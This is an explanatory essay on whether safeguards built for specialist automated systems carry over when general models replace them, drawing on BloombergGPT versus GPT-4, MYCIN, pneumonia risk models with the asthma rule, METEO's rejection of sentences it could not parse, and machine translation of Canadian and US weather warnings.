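# Does domain-specific safety engineering survive when general models overtake specialist ones?

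## What the question is and what a safeguard can be attached to

Domain-specific safety engineering means making an automated system safe for use in one field, such as medicine, banking or driving. For decades hospitals, banks and carmakers have done this work on *specialist models*, which are systems built or trained for a single field or task, like scoring credit applications or answering doctors' questions. A *domain safeguard* is any guardrail, validation procedure or evaluation designed for the hazards of one field.

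*General models* such as GPT, Gemini and Claude learn from broad data and serve many tasks. They now do many of these tasks better than the specialist systems built for them, and the question is what happens to the safeguards when a user switches. A rule programmed into the old system disappears with it, but a legal duty to test any device that doses insulin remains, because it applies however the insulin is dosed. For most safeguards, it is harder to tell whether they survive the switch.

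### How general methods overtake specialist systems

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research, is the best-known account of why specialist systems lose. Sutton argues that the price of computation has fallen exponentially, but the computing power available within a single research project looks fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what human experts know. This works at first. Over longer periods, computing power grows enormously and *general methods*, which learn from data and computation instead of relying on rules from experts, keep improving with it, while the built-in knowledge stops helping and starts to get in the way.

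Sutton's examples come from four fields. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the chess champion Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Something similar happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and other hand-designed features, but Sutton wrote that "today all this is discarded".

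The essay is about performance, not safety. Removing expert rules from chess programs endangered nobody. In a hospital, however, expert rules can both produce an answer and let a doctor see how the program reached it. Replacing them with a method that performs better also removes that check.

In finance, general models quickly overtook a specialist one. In March 2023, *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) presented a language model from the financial data company Bloomberg with 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was trained on 363 billion tokens, or word fragments, of financial text from Bloomberg's archives and 345 billion of general text. The team argued from earlier results in science and medicine that general models "cannot replace" specialist ones, and BloombergGPT beat the general models it was compared with on financial tasks by wide margins.

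The lead lasted months. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a study from Queen's University and J.P. Morgan, compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT's published scores on five datasets. The scores below are out of 100. They are F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, except for the last row, which is accuracy.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
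|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news (PhraseBank) | 51 | 86 |
| Sentiment in news and microblogs (FiQA) | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| Multi-step questions on financial figures (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 76.5 |

GPT-4 won four of the five, with no special training in finance. Li and colleagues thought its larger size might be the reason, which would fit Sutton's account, though one comparison can't separate size from the other differences between the two models. Some much smaller and narrower tools stayed ahead. A BERT model (an older, small language model) trained only on the headline task scored 95.4 there. On names, a classical statistical model had the best score in the test, 82.7, when its training documents resembled the test documents, and the worst, 17.2, when they did not.

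General models do not always overtake specialist ones. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) ranked 61 models on a suite of 30 medical benchmarks by win rate, a weighted average of how often a model beats the others. Extra medical training helped most of the base models that received it. On questions with checkable answers, it raised the win rate of Google's small Gemma 3 model from 0.321 to 0.378 and that of the larger one from 0.461 to 0.502. General models still ranked highest, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663. The suite includes little safety testing, so these figures don't show that one model is less dangerous than another.

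Medical images give a similarly mixed result. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared 18 models on 12 datasets. Specialists had their clearest advantage straight out of the box, on the kinds of image they had trained on, and light adaptation of a general model mostly cancelled it. (For text, they cite Vishwanath and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* put general models ahead of specialised clinical tools.)

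Many current specialist models are built on general ones. The medical Gemma, for example, is Gemma with further training. Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model, beat the general model it was built from. A newer general model of about the same size then scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2 on questions with checkable answers, though not on open-ended ones. A company that sells such a specialist has to decide whether to replace it every time a better base model comes out, even if the product keeps its name.

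### Inside the model, around it, or on the use

A *guardrail* is a mechanism that blocks, limits or redirects a system's outputs while the system runs. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an emergency trip that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects a dangerous temperature. *Validation* is evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system is fit for a stated purpose. For example, the plant could validate a new trip system by running it through a thousand simulated emergencies before relying on it.

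A *domain evaluation* is a test set or trial that measures performance and harm on a field's own tasks. Bloomberg had one for BloombergGPT. Wu and colleagues noted that researchers tend to build public tests from existing datasets, and that these tests may have little to do with how people will use the model, so they also scored it on internal tasks that matched its planned uses.

What happens to any of these in a replacement depends a good deal on where its designers attached it.

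Some safeguards are built into the model itself, such as rules, scripts and restricted vocabularies. A chatbot that can only choose among sentences a clinician wrote cannot invent a dangerous one, and a reviewer can read the whole script in advance. This guarantee comes from how the system is built, but itَ relies on the kind of human knowledge that Sutton advises researchers to stop building in. An engineer can paste the old script into a general model's instructions, but the model will only usually follow it, which gives patients a weaker guarantee.

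Filters, human review and interlocks (devices that hold back an action until some condition is met) are safeguards placed around the model. They belong to the *finished product* that the user meets, which includes the model, its instructions, data sources, filters and interface. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives an argument for why such safeguards can outlive a model. In it, an engineer takes a system A that fails dangerously in some set of situations and adds an independent monitor that can trigger the safe action by itself. A dangerous failure now requires both parts to fail, so the dangerous situations for the combination are a subset of those for A alone, and their total probability can't be higher.

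That argument holds whether A is a credit-scoring formula or GPT-4. But it doesn't establish how large the benefit is, which depends heavily on A, because a filter tuned to the old system's typical mistakes may miss most of the new one's. Salako and colleagues also allow for the rare case in which an added safety component makes things worse.

Safeguards can be attached to the use of a system. Laws, licences and required tests apply to an activity, whatever technology performs it. Littlewood and colleagues mention two such rules. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, the maker of a new medical device must show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. French railway law requires that any change leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. Rules like these survive a change of model easily. Their weak point is that which safety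 rules apply often depends on a product's *intended use*, the purpose its maker declares. If a company sells a general model as an assistant for everything, the rules for medical devices may never apply, even when patients ask it about their doses.

Each safeguard is then *kept* if it still applies unchanged, *rebuilt* if someone makes it again for the new system, or *dropped* if it no longer applies. Suppose Bloomberg had replaced BloombergGPT with GPT-4. It could have kept its internal test questions and run them on the new model right away. It would have had to rebuild any filter that relied on BloombergGPT's particular errors. It would have dropped the assurance it got from tracking the sources and usage rights of its own archive, because that record does not cover the text OpenAI trained on.

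It is also possible for only part of a safeguard to survive. For example, a regulator may keep its requirement for a thousand clean test runs word for word, even though the runs already completed provide little evidence because they tested a different system.

### Why test results do not pass to the replacement

A system that has gone through n trials without a failure may still fail. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, provided n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and credited it to Hanley.

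The derivation takes a few lines. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3% (more precisely, 2.95%). After 10,000, it is 0.03%. If people use the system a million times a year, the first bound is compatible with up to 30,000 failures a year and the second with up to 300.

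The rule holds only if the trials are independent, resemble real use, and all have the same probability of failure. Someone also has to notice any failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and for how long.

Replacing the system breaks the condition that every trial has the same probability of failure. Ten thousand clean trials of the old system don't measure the new system's failure rate, so the count goes back to zero. A hospital that had shown its old software's failure rate to be below 0.03% and then installs a general model can claim only a rate below 3% after the first hundred clean cases. The new model may well be safer, but the hospital has no trial evidence for that yet. If the supplier changes the model again before case 10,000, the count restarts before the hospital can claim 0.03%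 again.

Some safety standards are strict about this. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows an assessor to count past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this is arguably too strict. A small change rarely ruins a system, so they consider the old record still relevant but somewhat less so, though it is hard to say how much less.

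Littlewood and colleagues calculated worst-case failure rates for software that engineers believe to be better than its predecessor. In one of their cases, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is then at least 89%. For the other 11%, the cautious assumption is that the new system fails on every demand. That makes the worst-case expected failure rate 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about 11%, which is very poor for a system expected to be an improvement.

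A little testing repairs most of it. A system that always fails would not survive even one test, and after ten clean tests the worst case drops to about 0.5%. After 1,000 it is about 0.1%. There it stays, however long the testing goes on, because the assessor's stated beliefs never supported anything better than 1 in 1,000. (These are expected rates, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% bounds from the rule of three.)

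Littlewood and colleagues show, however, that an assessor who takes the old system's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Salako and colleagues also found that a longer clean record for the old system helps only up to a point. Beyond that point, lengthening the record increases the number of clean runs the new system needs, because the stated beliefs allow that the successor to an extremely reliable system may be much less reliable.

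All of this depends on the 90% figure. When engineers replace a reactor trip with another one built to the same specification, they can defend such a figure by pointing to known faults they fixed or better methods they used. The job and the surroundings also stay the same. A move to a general model usually changes more, and the evidence for "no worse" is mostly benchmark scores. An assessor considering replacing BloombergGPT with GPT-4 would have had five benchmark comparisons, one of which favoured BloombergGPT.

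## Medical expert systems and the pneumonia risk models of the 1990s

A hospital can have evidence about a system beyond its test results. Early medical AI systems followed reasoning that people had written by hand, so doctors could check that reasoning before it affected a patient.

MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules its developers have collected from specialists. Researchers at Stanford University began work on it in 1972 to advise doctors on severe bacterial infections. It had to work out which organisms were likely and recommend antibiotics, often before the laboratory had identified any.

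### Rules that a doctor could question

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules. In one well-known rule, if a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample comes from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then the conclusion, with a strength of 0.7, is that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a specialist's judgement of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, MYCIN combined them like this:

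a + b × (1 − a)

If a second rule pointed to *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.4, it would close 40% of the remaining gap between 0.7 and 1, for a total of 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. MYCIN also allowed for doubt about a rule's conditions by multiplying the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If that condition were half certain, the 0.7 would fall to 0.35.

The program worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one and checked their conditions. Some conditions depended on further rules, so it checked those as well. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

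This made explanations easy to produce. A doctor who wondered why MYCIN was asking a question could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that depended on the first rule's result. Typing HOW displayed the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion.

MYCIN's developers wanted each rule to be readable and changeable on its own, as they explained in *Major Lessons from This Work*, a later chapter on the project. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that infectious disease experts could easily correct what the system knew. This safeguard was inside the model and let specialists repair errors as well as detect them, because they could trace a recommendation they disagreed with to a rule and rewrite that rule.

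But MYCIN stored causes and coincidences in the same format. The fact that streptomycin can cause deafness would look much like the fact that, at one hospital, *E. coli* had infected proportionally more left-handed people. A doctor who typed WHY saw the rule but still had to judge whether there was a good reason for it.

### MYCIN's evaluation and why hospitals never used it

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. The team gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

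Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one of the ten prescribers was a computer program. An earlier evaluation had not been blinded in this way, and its results were hard to interpret.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
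| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five faculty specialists, who treated these infections professionally, averaged 55.5%. MYCIN did about as well as they did, but it led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. Ten cases are also too few to reveal much about rare failures. Even if they had been a random sample, ten cases without a missed organism would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Yu and colleagues say that further tests on several hundred cases confirmed the program's competence.

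MYCIN never went into routine use, largely for reasons unrelated to its advice. According to its developers in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy machine this could take 30 minutes to an hour. The developers also doubted that doctors wanted help, since most seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

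MYCIN's developers had planned a test on the wards but never ran it. Work on the system stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date. Readable rules were a safeguard only if specialists kept reading and revising them, and two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford.

A successor, ONCOCIN, did reach patients. From May 1981 it helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow chemotherapy plans, in sessions of five to seven minutes. Its developers kept working on explanation, partly because doctors in a survey had ranked it as the most important requirement. They thus partly rebuilt the safeguard that had been dropped with MYCIN.

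### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

By the 1990s computers could learn rules from patient records, which saved specialists the work of writing them. A University of Pittsburgh project that included Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's developers, compared this method with other ways of learning from data. The team wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, because hospital care cost many times more and most would be more comfortable at home.

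Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. Clinical experts picked 46 variables that might matter, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The team built its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

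The researchers compared eight methods. *Logistic regression*, the usual choice in medical studies, multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. A *neural network* passes the variables through layers of simple units whose connections are adjusted during training. The others were a rule learner, a decision tree with probabilistic branches, a method that looks up the most similar past patients, and three methods based on Bayesian statistics.

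In triage, the worst mistake is to send home a patient who then dies. The team therefore took the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death under each model and counted how many had died. The death rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% had died. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some comparisons more than two million, to show a real difference from logistic regression.

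The rule learner had its own protection against giving a "low risk" label to patients who would die. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, penalized a wrong "low risk" label more than a wrong "high risk" one when they selected the rules. If no rule matched a patient, the program defaulted to "high risk". The clinicians wanted at least 99% of "low risk" patients to survive. The program met this standard when the penalty for a wrong "low risk" label was 30 times as large. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients "low risk", and 15 of them had died. Fewer than half of its labels were correct because it labelled many survivors "high risk", so overall accuracy would have been the wrong way to choose a model for this job.

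*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the best-known account of the project, came much later. It reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, measured by *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the data described above, and on a second set of patients it scored 0.86 to logistic regression's 0.77.

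People often remember the second gap, which probably exaggerates the network's advantage. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives figures that match it. The data covered 2,287 patients, and the models predicted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as well as deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.829 with 800 training cases but only 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of the way it selected variables. Learned rules scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. On those data, a model that doctors could read would have been only slightly less accurate than the network.

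### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death among patients with pneumonia. Because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, the team asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting.

The doctors thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. This was the doctors' explanation, and Caruana doesn't report that anyone measured how much each part contributed.

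The rule accurately described patients who received that care. But a triage model has to estimate what will happen if a patient goes home, and going home is far more dangerous for an asthmatic. A hospital that followed the rule could withhold the treatment that made the rule accurate.

Ambrosino and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues in 1997, had warned about this kind of problem in general terms. All of their patients had been in hospital, so to use the predictions for triage, they had to assume that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would avoid the problem, but it would be unethical because some very sick people would be sent home.

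More testing on the same records wouldn't have helped either. The asthmatics among the test patients had also received intensive care, so a model got a better score by rating them as low risk. This is a serious weakness in any domain evaluation built from past cases. If the records reflect care that a new system would change, a dangerous answer can get a better score.

### Why the team set the network aside

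Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural network, but the team inferred that it must be there because the network had learned from the same patients and was better at finding patterns. They also knew they could remove it by retraining the network without asthmatics, deleting the asthma variable, or relabeling the asthmatics who survived as deaths.

The researchers worried about patterns in the network that they didn't know about. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The rule learner had exposed one such problem by luck, but the researchers had no practical way to search the network for others. Although the network had only about 600 weights, no single weight represented asthma or pregnancy.

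The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that someone could change to zero or a positive number.

This decision kept a safeguard by rejecting the more accurate replacement, and it may have cost money. Doctors had sent home 280 of the 686 test patients in the second set, and five of them had a bad outcome. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper estimated that a network would have sent 394 home, also with five bad outcomes. It put the savings from that reduction in admissions across US emergency departments at about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

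But 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital. The estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home, the same assumption that fails for asthmatics. It also compares the network with doctors' decisions at the time, not with a readable model, so it doesn't measure what the team gave up by choosing a readable model.

Simple models were useful in practice. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) also analysed 14,199 adult inpatients, and derived a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. In a later controlled trial with 1,743 patients, which the 2005 paper cites, clinicians who were given the output of a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia used fewer hospital resources, and their patients did no worse.

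### Additive models that experts can edit

Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on the 14,199 patients with a *generalised additive model*, which computes a separate score for each variable and adds the scores. Logistic regression does this too, but it fits a straight line to each variable. An additive model can learn a curve of almost any shape, so the risk from age can stay flat until 50, rise slowly until 66 and then climb steeply.

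The team also let the model learn a few scores for pairs of variables, such as age together with cancer. The full formula is

score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair. For pneumonia there were 46 curves and 10 grids. Doctors can look at all 56 as pictures, and these pictures are the whole model, not a simplified explanation of it.

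On the test patients, this additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.854 for the version without pairs and 0.843 for logistic regression. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read, reached 0.846. If the old network was about 0.02 better than logistic regression, the additive model recovered most of that advantage. Caruana later described the network and the additive model as equally accurate.

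The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but this time an expert could see it as a graph and either delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

The scores are log odds, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a total score s into a probability of death. The baseline of about −2.20 corresponds to a 10% risk. For a 45-year-old with asthma, the age term is −0.27, the published value for patients under 50. The other two terms, −0.30 for asthma and −1.60 for everything else about the patient, are invented for illustration.

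| | As learned | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age under 50 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| All other findings | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total score | −4.37 | −4.07 | −3.77 |
| Predicted risk of death | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Suppose the hospital sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 2%. It would send this patient home if it used the original model or the one without the asthma term, but would admit them if it used the redrawn version.

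The example also shows a limit of editing. Doctors know that the asthma term should be positive, but they can't estimate its size from the records, which contain too few asthmatics who went without the extra care. Someone has to choose the +0.30, much as MYCIN's specialists had to choose their certainty factors.

Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model. A model can learn part of the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, which this dataset also records. Keeping asthma in the data leaves the pattern where an expert can see and correct it.

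### Errors that nobody notices

One objection is that experts can correct only the errors they notice, and the pneumonia project supports it. In the additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. The likely reason is again earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. Deleting the asthma rule and declaring the model safe would have left them in place.

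Caruana and colleagues can reply that their method revealed these patterns. Because it shows every term, experts can check them one by one instead of waiting for a strange rule to turn up. Caruana's team also found a fault in the data this way. The graph for heart rate looked odd, and they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored every normal rate as zero.

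This reply works well against errors that look wrong to a doctor, but less well when a false pattern looks plausible or nobody can tell what a pattern means. For example, the predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently may explain the second, but they can't rule out that the second is an artifact of the model.

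Whether a pattern is an error can also depend on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep the asthma term as the model learned it, because it correctly predicts who will survive under current treatment. The same term is dangerous in triage. Inspecting the model's terms therefore works as a safeguard only if the inspector knows how the model will be used.

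Checking a model term by term becomes harder as the model grows. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best of the less readable methods they tested, but it had 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that contributed most to the predicted risk, rather than discussing the whole model. That can explain an individual prediction, but it can miss a bad term that matters mainly for other patients. The general chatbots that doctors now consult are far larger and have no separate asthma term that an expert could correct.

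## Machine translation of Canadian weather bulletins and warnings

METEO, which began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French in 1977, checked each sentence as it arrived. If it could not fully analyse a sentence, it produced no translation and passed the sentence to a person. The check had to work during translation because forecasts go out of date within hours. An expert has more time to study a pneumonia model's curves before a hospital uses it.

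### How METEO rejected sentences

TAUM, a machine translation group at the University of Montreal, developed METEO. The group had first tried to cover English in general, but Kittredge (1981) recalled that the grammars were too large for any computer's working memory and still incomplete. Weather bulletins use fewer words, with fewer meanings and simpler grammar.

According to *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), the program first checked a code that identified the type of message. It accepted regional and marine forecasts, for example, and left ice warnings and general summaries to human translators. It then expanded abbreviations, looked up the words in its dictionary, and worked out times, places and noun phrases. The result usually had to fit a standard structure, such as one weather condition changing into another.

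METEO rejected a whole sentence if a word was missing from its dictionary, or if the construction was ambiguous or outside its grammar. It didn't output a partial translation or a best guess.

One real bulletin contained the sentence "VARIABLE CLOUDINESS WITH FLURRIES", which appeared in French as "CIEL VARIABLE AVEC AVERSES DE NEIGE". If the forecaster had typed "FLURIES", METEO would not have found the word and would have sent the sentence to a translator, who would have recognised the typing error at once. A program that skipped unknown words might have published "CIEL VARIABLE". Because that is a normal forecast, a French reader would have had no way to tell that the snow was missing.

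The office had about 18,000 words a day to translate, and about 11,000 of them went to METEO. It translated roughly 80% of those without help, or half of the total workload, at a computing cost of three or four Canadian cents a word. Translators could handle what METEO rejected because the office needed them for the other bulletins anyway. Their job also became less tedious. Few translators had previously stayed longer than six months, but by the time Thouin wrote, all but one had been there at least two or three years.

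Rejection could not catch every error. If a forecaster typed "HIGH 21" instead of "HIGH 12", the wrong temperature would appear in the translation. METEO could also mistranslate a sentence it accepted, and translators had no way to reread the sentences it accepted. Thouin thought this unwise and wanted it changed. Chandioux (1996), METEO's developer, wrote that meteorologists would also revise the translations in a planned later version, METEO 96.

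### A statistical replacement

METEO's retirement is usually dated to 30 September 2001, when a competing program replaced it after an open government tender. But Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005), in *From the Real World to Real Words*, described METEO as still in daily use and credited it with translating bulletins from 2002 and 2003. They had no access to the program, so some of the translations they studied may have come from its successor.

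Langlais and colleagues tried to match METEO with general methods. They collected 4.3 million pairs of English and French sentences from published bulletins. To translate a sentence, their system first searched this collection and reused the old translation if it found one. Otherwise, a statistical engine built a new translation from short phrases learned from the same collection, and a small neural network helped choose among the candidates.

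The team tested the system on about 36,000 later sentences. The table gives the share of translations that differed at all from the published version, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the published wording from 0 to 100.

| Method | Differed from published translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the closest old translation | 23.4% | 87.7 |
| Statistical engine | 32.0% | 84.0 |
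| Statistical engine with neural network | 25.0% | 87.4 |
| Combined system | 20.8% | 89.6 |
| Statistical engine with neural network, new sentences only | 64.5% | 77.5 |

A 1985 evaluation of METEO by Canada's Translation Bureau found that 11% of 1,257 sentences differed from the final revised text. That figure and the combined system's 20.8% come from different tests, and a translation that differs may still be acceptable. In an informal check, people accepted 77% of a sample of the statistical translations that differed. If that rate held for the whole test, about 5% of the combined system's sentences were unacceptable (0.208 × 0.23).

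The last row of the table matters more for safety. METEO sent unfamiliar sentences to a person, while the statistical engine translated them all. Nearly two-thirds of those translations differed from the published version.

Langlais and colleagues thought that METEO had produced most of the French text in their collection. If so, the new system inherited much of METEO's vocabulary and phrasing, including work that linguists had put into its rules. It could not learn from the same text which sentences METEO had rejected and sent to a person, because published bulletins contain only finished translations and do not mark those sentences.

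### Why a wrong translation can read well

A statistical translator assigns a probability to each possible French sentence f, given the English sentence e, and looks for the most probable one:

best translation = argmax P(f | e)

One candidate always scores highest, even if all of them are poor. Part of the score also favours word sequences that are common in French, and so sentences that read well. A neural translator usually builds its sentence one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across its vocabulary, so it always has something to write next. Neither method has a built-in equivalent of METEO's missing dictionary entry.

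Langlais and colleagues give an example from the part of their system that reused old translations. For "HIGH 12 EARLY THIS MORNING", its ten best candidates included French sentences meaning "high of minus 12 this morning" and "fog patches early this morning". These were only candidates, but both would look normal in a forecast, so a reader who saw either one without the English original could not have spotted the mistake.

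Developers can add a form of rejection. The neural network in this system estimated how likely each candidate was to match the published translation exactly. The team used these estimates to choose the best candidate, but they could also have set a cut-off and sent sentences that fell below it to a translator. This would be a weaker safeguard than METEO's dictionary check, which gives a definite result, because the network can assign a high probability to a wrong translation.

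### Human revision of Canadian warnings

Warnings were harder to translate than routine forecasts. Langlais and colleagues reported that people still translated them by hand because the existing program could not handle them. Environment Canada gave the team five years of past warnings for experiments. In *Designing a machine translation system for Canadian weather warnings*, Gotti, Langlais and Lapalme (2013) then described a statistical system that translated warnings in both directions between French and English. They found that much of the difficulty lay in preparing the training texts and presenting the translations. They added information from outside weather forecasting, and tested the system with four manual evaluations and the standard automatic scores.

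Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024) explains that a program trained only on earlier weather bulletins and alerts drafted each translation. Specialist translators, available day and night, then checked the draft against the original. In the year to March 2023, the service issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins, averaging 55 words each. The agreed target was to finish 90% of the most urgent jobs within two minutes.

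The request includes eight drafts beside the translators' corrections. Some mistakes are obvious. In a thunderstorm warning, "Toonie size hail" (a toonie is a Canadian two-dollar coin) became "risque d'une pièce de deux dollars", or "risk of a two-dollar coin". The same draft also changed Rainy River, a town in Ontario, to the Saguenay, a region of Quebec more than 1,000 kilometres away, which is much harder to notice.

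Other drafts added weather that nobody had forecast:

- A statement about a cold front gained a prediction of showers.
- A marine statement about winds blowing out from the land gained the information that they were westerly. On Canada's Pacific coast the sea lies to the west, so this is nearly the opposite of what the forecaster meant.
- A hurricane statement described some effects as directly related to the storm when the forecaster had written "indirectly".

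The translators corrected all of these errors. The department chose the eight texts to illustrate its process, so they can't show how often the system omits or invents content. They do show that training a translation system only on weather texts doesn't prevent either error.

For warnings, Canada kept the human translator and added a machine draft. This process had no equivalent of METEO's automatic rejection, so translators had to read every draft in full. That protects against errors METEO's check would have missed, but it also means paying specialists to be on duty at all hours and asking them to find a wrong wind direction in a fluent paragraph within about two minutes.

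### US warnings without a human check

The US National Weather Service has gone further. For years it relied on bilingual forecasters, who translated warnings on top of their other work. Most offices had nobody to translate into most languages, so without machine translation many people would have received warnings in English.

The service first tried a commercial Google translation model and then hired Lilt, an AI translation company. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lilt adapted a language model with 60,000 to 80,000 words of weather text and a glossary of approved terms. Forecasters in Puerto Rico corrected its Spanish drafts, and the model learned from the corrections. A hurricane advisory that had taken them 45 minutes to an hour now took five to seven minutes.

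The specialists' knowledge is therefore still in the system. For example, the Puerto Rico office had always translated "thunderstorm" as "tronada", but Cuban and Mexican colleagues didn't recognise the word, so the glossary now has "tormenta eléctrica". General translators can do badly on such terms. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook's automatic translator turned the Spanish for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness", though one error by an older tool is weak evidence of how current general models would do.

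The service can send urgent warnings straight to the model, with no person checking the translation. *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026) reports accuracy scores above 95%, but the lack of human checks limits what these headline figures can show. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues publish scores that measure how closely the model's suggestions match a human translator's edits. Lilt doesn't calculate these scores for unedited translations, and the researchers don't report how often those translations leave something out.

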